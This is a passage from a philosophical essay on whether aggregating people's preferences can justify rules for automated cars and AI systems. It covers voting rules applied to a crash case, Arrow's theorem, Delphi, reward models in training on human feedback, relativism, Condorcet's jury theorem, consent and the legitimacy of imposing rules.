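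In tests on the Moral Machine data, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the separate voter models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changes the winner. It is less certain that the models describe the voters correctly, because each has 23 weights estimated from only 14 answers. In a simulation, models based on 30 comparisons per voter found the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons per voter raised this to 92.4%.

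Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the list of features is contentious. It includes gender and profession, which many people think a car should ignore, but leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm. Their system therefore could not represent the crash case, where the options differ mainly in who faces which risk.

Some of the same researchers worked on a more modest project, WeBuildAI, with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that distributes donated food to hundreds of organisations such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. These voters knew the work and had a stake in it, and the next delivery could correct a bad decision. Cars have no comparable list of stakeholders, because almost everyone uses roads, and a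 fatal crash can't be corrected.

### A hundred voters and three winners

Suppose a regulator does without models and asks 100 people to rank the three options in the crash case.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | PAVEMENT | WALL | BRAKE |
| 35 | BRAKE | WALL | PAVEMENT |
| 20 | WALL | BRAKE | PAVEMENT |

The result depends on how the regulator counts:

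- Plurality counts only first choices, so PAVEMENT wins with 45.
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes its votes on. WALL goes out, its 20 votes move to BRAKE, and BRAKE wins by 55 to 45.
- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. WALL wins with 120 points, against 90 each for PAVEMENT and BRAKE. WeBuildAI used this method, according to Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*.
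- Pairwise majority voting compares two options at a time. WALL beats PAVEMENT by 55 to 45 and BRAKE by 65 to 35, so it wins again.

The voters' preferences are the same in each case, but the person most likely to die is C under plurality, A or B under instant runoff, and the passenger under the other two methods.

Plurality looks the worst of the four here, because it picks PAVEMENT, which a majority of voters rank last and which would lose to either alternative head to head. A contractualist may object most to WALL, even though it seems closest to a consensus because nobody ranks it last. The passenger's complaint against WALL is the strongest that anyone in the crash has against any option, and the rankings can reflect that complaint only if the voters happen to care about it.

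The theorem that most voting rules agree covers both plurality and the Borda count. Those two rules disagree here, so no summary model of the kind the theorem assumes could reproduce these 100 voters' rankings. Averaging in the third step would have to replace them with rankings on which the two rules agree, and the conflict would disappear before the car applied any voting rule.

### What Arrow proved

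Arrow's impossibility theorem, which limits votes among moral theories, was originally about votes among people. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings into a ranking for the whole group, and asked for four things:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
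- No single voter always gets their way.

With three or more options, no rule can satisfy all four conditions.

The crash case shows why the third condition matters. Under plurality, PAVEMENT beats BRAKE by 45 to 35. Without the wall, the 20 people who prefer WALL would vote for BRAKE, which would win by 55 to 45. So the car drives at C only because there is a wall nearby, even though it doesn't hit the wall. Instant runoff has a similar fault. BRAKE wins when all three options are available, but if a row of bollards blocked the pavement, WALL would beat BRAKE by 65 to 35.

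Pairwise majority voting satisfies the third condition but doesn't always produce a ranking, as happened with the credence-weighted votes on bail. If the 35 people who favour BRAKE ranked PAVEMENT second and WALL last, the majorities here would form a cycle too. The original voters avoided this because none of them ranked WALL last, but a designer can't count on other voters to do the same.

Arrow's theorem means that a designer has to give up at least one attractive condition and needs a reason for choosing that one, but it doesn't show that collective choices are meaningless. Sensitivity to extra options is a serious fault in a car, because planning software generates many nearly identical paths. If the car finds two ways of mounting the pavement, and the 45 votes for PAVEMENT split into 23 and 22, BRAKE wins under plurality with 35.

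Averaging scores, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, avoids this fault. An outcome's score doesn't depend on the other options, so removing a losing option never changes the winner. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because scores, unlike rankings, show how strongly people prefer one outcome to another.

But the scores then have to mean the same thing for different voters, which again requires a common scale. In this model, a voter who chooses more consistently has larger weights and so more influence. Suppose one voter prefers x to z with a probability of 98%, while three others prefer z to x with a probability of 69%. The score difference between x and z is +2 for the first voter and −0.5 for each of the others. The average is +0.125, so the car chooses x, although three of the four voters prefer z. This might be reasonable if consistency showed strength of conviction, but it may only show that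 someone applied a simple rule while clicking through the game.

### When averaging erases a minority

Feffer and colleagues studied what averaging does to a minority. In their model, the population consists of two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. We can picture each group's weights as an arrow, with both arrows the same length. The average then points somewhere between them, closer to the majority's. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority gets its way in this share of the disputed ones:

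(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority)

For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Of these, the minority gets its way in |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always gets less than its 30% share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. When they disagree about everything, averaging erases the minority's view.

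These figures assume that everyone answers honestly. If both groups answer strategically, the majority can exaggerate its view enough to cancel out the minority's influence. When the two groups' weights are 90° apart, a majority of 70% can report weights about 25° further from the minority's than its real ones, and the average then matches what the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority wins every dispute whenever the groups reach a stable outcome, meaning that neither could gain by changing its report. With a minority of 30%, a stable outcome exists if the angle between the groups' real weights is below about 155°.

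The strategic result is less worrying for the Moral Machine than it sounds, because players couldn't report weights directly and didn't know what others had answered. Strategic answers are more likely when a few organised parties know each other's views. The result for honest voters is more general, but whether it shows a "tyranny of the majority" depends on what averaging is compared with. If the two groups voted on each dilemma, the majority would win them all, so a minority does better under honest averaging than under ordinary majority rule.

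The alternatives also have problems. A designer could take the median of each weight instead of the mean, which gives individuals no reason to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Or the designer could pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences, which gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of getting its way. With the 100 voters, this means a 45% chance of PAVEMENT, 35% of BRAKE and 20% of WALL. Feffer and colleagues report that economists have found this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance.

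Even proportional influence would not be enough to protect some minorities. Suppose street vendors are 1% of the voters. At an angle of 90°, averaging would give them their way in about 0.6% of disputes, and a proportional method would give them 1%. They would lose nearly every time under either method, although PAVEMENT endangers them more than anyone else, because both methods count everyone's preferences equally, including those of people whose lives are not at risk.

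### Delphi, and the average moral judgment

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model that gave moral verdicts on situations people typed in. They trained it on short descriptions of situations paired with crowd workers' judgments. Its verdict on killing a bear was "It's wrong", but its verdict on killing a bear to save your child was "It's okay". It judged exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child to be wrong.

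The Delphi paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), claims only to describe people's moral common sense. It leaves open whether this description implies anything about what people should do, and it recommends adding top-down principles to the system's bottom-up learning to reduce bias. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues doubt that Delphi can be merely descriptive. They argue that a system that outputs "It's wrong" is prescribing something, whatever its makers intend.

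They also objected to treating the average judgment as the correct one. Nobody can check an average moral judgment the way anyone with a scale can check a crowd's average guess of an ox's weight, which can be very accurate. The average moral judgment may simply reproduce a common prejudice. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe.

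The training data had more ordinary faults too. Many of the situations came from Reddit, and in the datasets that described the people judging them, those people were overwhelmingly white and American. The data also mixed moral judgments with other kinds. For example, Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sound medical advice but not really a moral judgment.

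A developer could partly meet the first objection by changing the output to something like "most of our annotators thought this was wrong". The objection about averages is harder to meet, because more data would only measure the prejudice more precisely. Talat and colleagues go further, arguing that automating moral decisions is incompatible with ethics as a social process, which needs debate and dissent. Taken strictly, their argument would also count against a rule programmed into a car after a parliament had debated it for years. The argument is more convincing as a demand that people be able to see and challenge the rule, which they couldn't easily do with Delphi.

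Delphi's makers added a disclaimer against using its outputs as advice for humans. The system is now mostly of historical interest because general-purpose chatbots answer the same kinds of question. But developers train these chatbots on many people's judgments too, usually without describing this as a way to settle moral questions.

### The election inside training on human feedback

In the usual method, developers show people pairs of answers from a language model and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. A common assumption is that people prefer answer x to answer z with probability

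P(x over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(z)))

The method uses only one r for everybody, so it treats disagreement between people as random error around a shared opinion, even though it looks like measurement rather than voting.

Suppose the answers are recommendations for the crash case, and the same 100 people compare each pair once. The scores that best fit their choices are 0 for PAVEMENT, 0 for BRAKE and about 0.41 for WALL. The reward model predicts that 60% of people prefer WALL to either alternative, but 55% actually prefer it to PAVEMENT and 65% prefer it to BRAKE. The model also predicts an even split between PAVEMENT and BRAKE, although 55 of the 100 prefer BRAKE.

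This is the same order as in the Borda count. When people compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores always rank the options by their total wins. WALL wins 55 + 65 = 120, which is its Borda score. The developer has therefore used the Borda count, perhaps without knowing it.

A language model that only maximised these scores would recommend WALL every time, although only 20 of the 100 people rank it first. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its earlier behaviour, so its recommendations may still vary somewhat. The result also depends on which pairs the developer shows people. If nobody compared WALL with BRAKE, the two would tie for first place, since each beats PAVEMENT by 55 to 45.

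*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this part of training the feedback aggregation layer. The survey covers research showing when alignment methods provably violate the properties that voting theorists want, and argues that there are more explicit and principled ways to handle disagreement.

### Does voting theory settle the moral choices or move them?

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should make these choices deliberately, using methods from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. These methods should help decide which people give feedback, what kind of feedback they give, and how developers combine and use it. The same applies to a written constitution for a language model if it is meant to represent many people's views.

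One property they emphasise is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of an option should not change the result. Plurality fails this test, since adding a second path onto the pavement did change the result. Another is strategy-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Plurality fails this test too. The 35 people who favour BRAKE could pretend to prefer WALL, which would then beat PAVEMENT by 55 to 45 and give them their second choice instead of their last.

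Seth Baum argued in 2020 that designers who build AI on society's aggregate views must still decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Kevin Baum (a different philosopher) and Slavkovik, whose similar view was discussed under moral uncertainty, defend this position against Conitzer and colleagues. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik add that social aggregation often moves the moral choices to places where they are harder to see.

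The 100 voters illustrate all three decisions:

- *Whose views count.* If 20 of the 45 people who favour PAVEMENT live outside the city where the cars will run, and the regulator leaves them out, BRAKE beats PAVEMENT on first choices by 35 to 25.
- *How to measure views.* If the regulator asks people to name the two options they find most tolerable, rather than the one they like best, all 100 name WALL.
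- *How to combine them.* With complete rankings from the same 100 people, each of the three options wins under at least one reasonable method.

Baum and Slavkovik also doubt that every decision should be made collectively. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that some matters should be left to individuals, and showed that guaranteeing even a minimal version of this right can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. Baum and Slavkovik's example is a person who thinks nudity is wrong and wants a phone that blocks nude images, a choice that seems to be nobody else's business. In the crash case, a regulator might give passengers a veto over being driven into walls, much as the German commission refused to require car users to sacrifice themselves. WALL would then be unavailable even if all 100 voters preferred it.

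Even anonymity, the requirement that a vote count the same whoever casts it, is open to question. Baum and Slavkovik think people's backgrounds and experience can sometimes justify giving their views special weight. This might help the street vendors, but someone would have to decide who else qualifies, and most groups could probably give a reason why they should.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Conitzer and colleagues list whom to ask and what feedback to collect among the questions to answer, so they don't treat voting as neutral. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject aggregation, but ask designers to state its assumptions and leave it open to challenge and revision. The two sides differ over how much voting theory can contribute. Voting theory can prove that plurality is vulnerable to clones, but not that this flaw is worse than ignoring the strength of people's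 preferences.

Moving a moral choice can still be progress if people agree more about who should vote than about whom a car should hit, but it's less clear that they would agree about how to count the votes. Suppose the regulator asks the 100 voters to choose between plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count, and they all know which option each method would select. The 45 who want PAVEMENT will rank plurality first, the Borda count second and instant runoff third, and the other two groups will also rank the methods by their results. Whichever of the three methods the regulator uses to count these rankings, that method wins. The voters could avoid this by choosing a method before they knew the rankings of the options, but the regulator would still need some way to count that vote.

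## Whether acceptance can make a rule right, or show that it is

Suppose a city votes on the crash case, using a counting method nobody objected to beforehand, and 80% of the voters choose PAVEMENT. C can still ask why other people's votes should make it right to drive a car at C. Someone who thinks the vote justifies PAVEMENT to C could be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own argument: that acceptance makes a rule right, that acceptance is good evidence that a rule is right, or that the vote is an agreement that binds C.

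In *The Immoral Machine*, the philosopher John Harris (2019) says he thinks the Moral Machine project relied on an argument of this kind, which he reconstructs in four steps. First, researchers find out what "public morality" prefers. Second, they claim popular acceptance for these preferences, and persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions to any dilemma they might meet. Third, they presume that the citizens' agreement gives a moral licence. Fourth, they take this licence to permit companies to program cars that spare or condemn people outside the car when those people's deaths would save its occupants. Harris argues that the project fails at all four steps.

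This is rather unfair to Awad and colleagues, who claimed only that surveys help to identify what citizens expect. The last step also fits their data badly, because players slightly preferred sparing pedestrians to sparing passengers. But a company or a regulator could easily use the survey to take the third step, which needs a defence that the survey can't supply.

### From what people think to what is right

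David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Kim and colleagues make the same complaint about attempts to teach machines human values by observation, and call the mistake the naturalistic fallacy. G. E. Moore, who coined the name in 1903, used it mainly for attempts to define "good" as a natural property such as pleasure. Kim and colleagues use a more modest version from the philosopher Daniel Singer, which holds that no valid argument runs from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. Their example of the fallacy is "Few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical." The conclusion doesn't follow because nothing in the premise is about right or wrong.

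The argument "Most voters accept PAVEMENT, therefore PAVEMENT is right" has the same gap. An extra premise would close it, such as that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values people actually show. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. They also describe Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned conversation from Twitter users. Some users posted racist and misogynistic remarks, Tay replied with similar remarks, and Microsoft ended the experiment.

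Developers can choose better examples. One team built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues suspect it would have learned to jostle people if its designers had trained it on a crowded New York street. The wheelchair behaved well because someone had chosen well-behaved pedestrians for it to learn from, using a standard that did not come from watching pedestrians.

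The same thing happened, less visibly, in the Moral Machine, whose scenarios left out race. Kim and colleagues see no fallacy in using the answers to describe a culture's preferences. But leaving out race was an ethical choice, and nobody had scrutinized the preferences about age or social status in the same way.

A utilitarian might offer a different premise, that following people's preferences maximises utility. Kim and colleagues reply that "utility" has two meanings. Software can assign higher numbers to the options a person prefers, but a moral utilitarian wants to maximise something valuable in itself, such as happiness. A voter who gives C's survival a low score because C is a foreigner has expressed a preference, but the score does not measure how much happiness or other value C's life contains.

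The charge of fallacy is sound, but it shows only that anyone who argues from acceptance to rightness needs a moral premise. It leaves open whether any such premise is true. The examples of cheating and slavery count against copying whatever people happen to do. Someone could still propose that a rule is right *for a community* if the community accepts it as part of its morality, and several philosophers have defended something close to that.

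### Relativism and conventionalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates three claims that are often called moral relativism. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies disagree deeply about morality. Metaethical relativism is the claim that the truth or justification of a moral judgment is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. The third claim is that people should tolerate those they disagree with. Only the metaethical claim could make acceptance a source of rightness, and disagreement alone doesn't establish it, since one side may be wrong. Relativists therefore add that some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the facts and reasoned well, because the two sides start from different moral frameworks and there is no neutral way to choose between them.

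In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Gilbert Harman compares moral judgments to judgments of height. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without a comparison group. In the same way, Harman thinks, an act is right or wrong only in relation to some set of moral demands, so it would make no sense to ask whether PAVEMENT is wrong without specifying which demands.

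Harman also has a conventionalist theory of where the demands come from. *Justice and Moral Bargaining* (Harman, 2009) holds that all of morality consists of conventions that people reach by continual tacit bargaining. Hume's example was two rowers who fall into a common rhythm without promising each other anything. People with different powers and resources bargain in a similar way, and Harman thinks this explains why most of them treat the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harming. A strong duty to help would mostly benefit the poor and weak at the expense of the rich and strong, so the compromise includes only a weak one. If Harman is right, Foot's explanation of the trolley and surgeon cases rests on a compromise between people with different interests.

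Acceptance makes some rules right, such as driving on the left in England and on the right in France. Harman points out that this does not support relativism, because drivers in both countries fall under the same deeper principle, to use the side that law and custom designate. Much of ordinary driving depends on conventions like this, and an automated car has to learn them. But PAVEMENT is a different sort of rule. A country that agrees on the left is about as well off as one that agrees on the right, but wider agreement on PAVEMENT does not make C as safe as C would be under BRAKE.

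Harman's relativism also gives less support than one might expect to justifying a rule by polling. He finds the view that something is wrong if a group thinks it is wrong implausible, and doubts that it even counts as relativism, since it looks like a single moral principle meant for everybody. In his own view, a moral demand applies to a person only if that person accepts it, or fails to accept it only through ignorance, bad reasoning or some non-moral mental defect. Accepting a demand means intending to act on it. By that standard, many of the people in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys may not have accepted the self-sacrificing car, because they approved of it but did not much want to buy one.

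More awkwardly, on Harman's view, a rule does not bind people just because others accept it. If a manufacturer understands all the facts, reasons well and still doesn't accept the city's rule, then it is under no moral demand to follow the rule, even if 80% of voters accept it. Harman applies this even to murder. He thinks some professional criminals are neither ignorant nor confused and have no qualms about killing, and that the moral demand not to kill does not apply to them. Many people will take that as a reason to reject his assumption about when demands apply. But a relativist who rejects it still has to explain how the majority's acceptance of a rule places a demand on people who don't accept it.

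### Reformers, visitors and people with two communities

One objection is that Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" arises again within relativism. "PAVEMENT is right according to this city's morality" sounds like a description, which even the voters' opponents could accept. Relativists answer that the sentence guides action when members say it to each other, because a member who says "PAVEMENT is right for us" is telling other members what they may do. That answers the objection for members. But if C is visiting from a town that voted for BRAKE, C learns something about the city but has not yet been given a reason to accept PAVEMENT.

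Reformers are harder to reconcile with the view that acceptance makes a rule right. If that view is correct, people who opposed slavery in a society that accepted it were mistaken by definition, and abolition was a change but not an improvement. The 20% who voted against PAVEMENT would likewise be mistaken. If support fell from 80% to 49% after the first death, the same manoeuvre would become wrong, although nothing about it or its victims had changed.

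Relativists can reply with a distinction, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between what people think their moral code requires and what its fundamental standards really imply. Some people in the United States opposed slavery before the Civil War, and progress may have come when others accepted what their existing values implied. Harman agrees that people can use some of the principles they accept to criticise others. A dissident in the city could remind the voters that they also believe people should not have to suffer from dangers they did nothing to create.

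This reply works well for a relativist, but it weakens the case for relying on polls. If the deeper standards determine what is right, 80% of the voters can be wrong about PAVEMENT, and their vote is at most evidence of what those standards imply. The reply also doesn't account for reformers who reject the fundamental standards themselves. According to the encyclopedia, it is not obvious that every supposed case of moral progress consisted of people bringing their practices into line with values they already held.

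A dissident can also ask why the society's fundamental standards have any authority. One answer is that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept them. But it is hard to see why only members should count, and if all reasonable people count, the view is no longer very relativist. Another answer is that people agreed to the standards by bargaining. But a few members may have held great power over the rest, and although it may have been prudent for the weak to agree, prudence under pressure doesn't obviously create a moral obligation. This answer may also lead to a regress, because the principle that people should keep their agreements would itself need a prior agreement.

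A conventionalist can reject the demand for a deeper authority because the demand assumes what conventionalism denies. This position is consistent, but it gives the street vendor no reason to go along with PAVEMENT except that defying the convention would leave the vendor worse off.

People belong to a nation, a city, and often a religion and a profession, and these groups may hold opposite views, which raises the question of whose acceptance counts. Harman accepts that such conflicts can arise for an individual. In Sophocles' play, Antigone has a duty to bury her brother and a duty to obey the king, who forbids the burial. Harman thinks that if she accepts both moralities, it can be true that she ought to bury him relative to one and that she ought not to relative to the other.

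A driverless taxi can't act on that answer, because it must either mount the pavement or stay on the road. If it takes a French passenger from Strasbourg across the Rhine to Kehl, it could sensibly follow German law after the bridge, but the reason would be that Germany has jurisdiction there. The encyclopedia adds that choosing the relevant group is itself a morally significant decision, and that there is no objective way to divide humanity into the right groups. A relativist could instead say that what is right depends on each individual's values. This would avoid the problem of overlapping groups, but a company could no longer cite acceptance as a reason to give its whole fleet one rule.

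### The odds that a majority is right

Public acceptance could be evidence that a rule is right without making it right, just as a thermometer reading is evidence that a room is warm without making it warm. The best-known argument that majorities are trustworthy in this way is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785.

Suppose there are two options, one of which is correct, and an odd number *n* of voters. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority chooses correctly is

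P(majority right) = Σ (n choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, either all three are right (17%) or exactly two are (41%), so the majority is right about 57% of the time. The gain is small at first and then becomes very large:

| Each voter's chance of being right | 1 voter | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
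| 0.55 | 55% | 57% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 43% | 16% | 0.1% |

The majority in a large enough crowd is almost certain to be right if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and almost certain to be wrong if each is slightly less likely. If most people in a region share a prejudice against Roma people, as in Talat and colleagues' example, a large poll on how to treat them would be less reliable than asking one resident at random.

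Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider the theorem as a reason to let the public, rather than moral experts, choose the rules AI systems follow. They say real votes almost never satisfy its assumptions of independence and competence. Versions with weaker assumptions exist, but someone would still have to show that the vote in question satisfies them.

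Independence fails whenever something misleads many voters at once. Suppose that in three votes out of four, the question is clear and each voter has a 0.60 chance of being right, while in the fourth, a misleading question lowers everyone's chance to 0.40. Each voter is right 55% of the time on average. But 101 voters produce a correct majority only about 74% of the time, and 1,001 voters, or even forty million, can't do better than 75%. Adding voters cancels out individual errors but doesn't correct for the misleading question. Surveys of moral preferences can have this problem because answers can depend on the wording, as they may have done in Bigman and Gray's question about equal treatment.

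Competence is even harder to establish. To test whether voters do better than chance on crash dilemmas, a researcher would need a list of the correct answers, and Delphi's critics said nobody has one. Even a very large majority doesn't show that voters are competent. If they are independent and equally competent, an 88% majority suggests that each is right either about 88% of the time or about 12% of the time, and the result is consistent with both.

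Researchers could test people's moral judgment on easy cases, such as whether a car should hit a dog or a child, but a good score would be only weak evidence that their answers can be trusted where moral theories conflict. Easy cases are easy because every theory implies the same answer.

### Would experts do better?

Steingrüber and Baum also point out that the same theorem applies to a committee of moral experts. Eleven independent experts who are each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority in about 92% of cases. Matching them would take only about 200 ordinary voters who are each right 55% of the time. But if a misleading question limits the accuracy of the public's majority to 75%, adding voters will never bring it up to the experts' level. The experts' accuracy may also be limited, since people who read the same books and trained in the same departments probably make some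 of the same mistakes.

All this assumes that moral experts exist and that others can identify them. Kim and colleagues discuss a system by Anderson and Anderson, who trained software on the intuitions of professional ethicists. If the reason for using ethicists is that they usually judge correctly, checking this requires valid principles that don't come from them, and anyone who had such principles could program them directly. Kim and colleagues add that experts notoriously disagree, and cite evidence that professional ethicists' intuitions do not differ markedly from other people's. This evidence weakens the case for a committee but does little to support relying on public opinion instead. An ethicist may still be better than most people at noticing when an argument is invalid or a question leaves something out, and these skills are easier to check than moral judgment as a whole.

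### A fact for the voters to find

The theorem also assumes that one option is correct regardless of what the voters think. A relativist who says that acceptance makes a rule right therefore can't use the theorem to support that claim. If the majority's view is right by definition, the majority is always right, whatever its size and whether or not its members judge independently.

Steingrüber and Baum see a tension here for other supporters of public choice as well. One reason for asking the public is that nobody can be sure whether moral questions have objective answers, but the theorem works only if they do. The tension seems manageable. Someone unsure whether a moral question has an objective answer can reason that if it does, a competent and independent majority will probably find it, and if it doesn't, following the majority can't lead to a wrong answer. But this person cannot treat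 the vote as showing that an objective answer exists.

The theorem also requires voters to judge which rule is right. A person who votes against PAVEMENT because she sells newspapers on the pavement is legitimately expressing an interest, but she isn't making that judgment. The Moral Machine asked players to choose the outcome they preferred. Some will have treated this as a moral question and others as a matter of taste, so their combined answers are a poor measure of either moral judgment or taste.

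### Contracts that nobody signed

A contract can bind people whether or not its terms are the best available. If the city's vote were a contract, its supporters could answer C by saying that C had agreed, without having to show that PAVEMENT is right or that the voters are good judges.

C may have voted against the rule, been too young to vote, or moved to the city last week. Supporters can appeal instead to what C *would* have agreed to. If C had had an equal chance of being any of the four people in the crash, C would have preferred PAVEMENT, which has the lowest average risk of death. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to such arguments in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In one of his examples, a man would have sold a painting he owned for $100 on Monday, when he did not know what it was worth. On Tuesday he learns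 that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to that price on Monday.

Contractualists can accept Dworkin's objection without giving up their theories, because Rawls and Scanlon don't claim that anybody has promised anything. They imagine an agreement to find out which rules are fair, and the reasons people would have for agreeing justify those rules. But then the vote plays no part in the justification, since the reasons would be equally good if nobody had voted.

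An actual poll has the opposite defect. Real people answered it, but their answers do not show that nobody could reasonably reject the rule. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 residents approve of PAVEMENT and the 100 who reject it are street vendors. Acceptance is 99%, but the vendors may still have the strongest complaint. Even a unanimous vote would not be enough if the vendors said yes because the council issues their licences, or because they had never heard of a car that would stay on the road. Some refusals are also unreasonable. A poll gives a driver who rejects any rule that would slow him by a second the same weight as a vendor who rejects a rule that could kill him, so somebody has to look at their reasons to tell the two objections apart.

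Genuine consent would carry more weight than a poll, because a person who knowingly and freely accepts a risk usually has much less to complain about later. Taebi thinks that people have a moral right to be informed about a risk and to consent to it before anyone imposes it on them. But he recognizes that the model of a patient consenting to an operation does not extend easily to roads and power stations. As he notes, quoting the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, informed consent goes with an individual veto, and no engineering project could give a veto to everyone it affects. A majority's consent is easier to get, but whether the majority may impose the rule on people who have not consented is a question about legitimacy.

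Using the roads is poor evidence of consent when people have no reasonable alternative. In 1748, Hume rejected a similar argument about obedience to governments. He compared it to saying that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep freely consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. A vendor who could avoid the cars only by giving up her work has a less desperate choice, but her presence on the pavement still does little to show that she has agreed to anything.

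### People whom a survey does not reach

Most of these difficulties arise even when acceptance studies question the people at risk. Taebi's main example of what such studies miss is a shared underground repository for nuclear waste, where many of the people at risk are not questioned. By international consensus, a country that produces nuclear waste is responsible for disposing of it. When Taebi wrote, waste organisations from several EU states were exploring a shared repository, for which one country would take in other countries' waste.

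Such a repository could benefit later generations. With several countries to choose from, planners could pick the rock most likely to contain the waste. Having fewer sites would also reduce the danger that someone in the distant future, after all records had disappeared, would dig into one by accident. But the host country would bear a burden that others had created. Taebi thinks national and local acceptance is necessary for such a project but not sufficient.

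Suppose that 70% of the host country's adults say in a poll that they would accept spent nuclear fuel. The fuel remains dangerous for something like 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations, and the poll covers only part of one generation. It also leaves out neighbouring countries. In an article for the Carnegie Council, Taebi imagines that Slovenia is willing to take the waste, and asks whether Austria, Italy, Croatia and Hungary should have a say and, if so, how. He also cites wind parks that the wider public supports but people living beside them oppose. In such cases, whether a survey finds acceptance depends on how large an area it covers.

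The people who did answer may have said yes for poor reasons. Some may have known too little, like the communities in Louisiana that nominated sites for a "chemical facility". Others may have needed the money. Compensation is reasonable when one place takes on a burden for the benefit of many, but Taebi repeats a warning by Hannis and Rawles that it can become a bribe. If a poor country accepts a payment that a rich one would refuse for the same waste, the difference may reflect only how badly each needs the money. Relying on acceptance alone could therefore regularly send waste from richer countries to poorer ones.

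An obvious reply to Taebi is that turning down a poor country's offer would leave it poorer and would insult it. That is a strong reason not to forbid such deals outright, but it is compatible with his point, because he doesn't say that the host's consent is worthless. A deal can be unfair even if the country is right to accept it as the best one available.

A survey also won't reveal the conflict between fairness to later generations, which favours a shared repository, and fairness between countries today, which counts against it. A "yes" or "no" doesn't show whether the respondent weighed either. Taebi suggests asking people in every country to answer as though the waste would come to them, since it would be very hard to keep them from knowing where it will go. He expects cautious answers but thinks any agreement they reached would be fair to everyone taking part.

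The same method would work for cars. A city could ask every voter to answer as someone who sells newspapers on the pavement all day. But people who picture only the burden may all refuse it. In the repository case, the waste already exists, and if every country refuses to host the shared site, each will have to bury its own, some in worse rock. A fair question would also have to describe that outcome, so that people could compare it with the burden of hosting.

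## Whether acceptance gives the right to impose a rule

The city that voted 80% for PAVEMENT could defend its rule as legitimate instead of claiming that it is right. It could argue that residents disagree, nobody can prove any of them correct, and cars need some rule, so the vote gives the city the right to choose one. If this argument succeeds, the city may impose the rule even if C still thinks it is wrong.

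### The gap that disagreement leaves

If a city could prove PAVEMENT correct, it could cite the proof to justify imposing the rule. But reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much, and even about whether such questions have a single correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum think this disagreement should make us uncertain, and that the uncertainty leaves a "justificatory gap" where the proof would have been. Supporters of democratic approaches want to fill the gap politically, by justifying the rule on the grounds that everyone it affects had a say in it.

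People can disagree about more than morality when deciding what a machine should do, because the machine also has to deal with law and manners. In one of Steingrüber and Baum's examples, taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine but illegal. People who agree that it is morally fine can still disagree about whether a machine should help.

The main alternative is to let experts in ethics choose the rules, which Steingrüber and Baum call the epistocratic approach. Either approach can use the same software. Experts could give the human feedback used in training, and a public assembly could write a constitution for the machine, although feedback sounds more democratic and a constitution sounds more like the work of experts. Steingrüber and Baum therefore treat both methods as ways of putting rules into a machine, whoever chose them. This separates the two steps a little too neatly,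 because the usual training method combines people's choices in something like a Borda count and so partly determines which rules are chosen.

One argument for asking the public is that it leads to better rules. The jury theorem is one version of this argument. Another is that people know what is good for them, so street vendors would notice a danger that a panel of experts had overlooked. But people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, and a majority can overlook the vendors too. Experts who interviewed the vendors might do just as well. A supporter of democracy who wants an argument that doesn't depend on the public choosing better rules has to show that rule by experts would wrong people even if the experts chose good ones.

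### Authority and coercion

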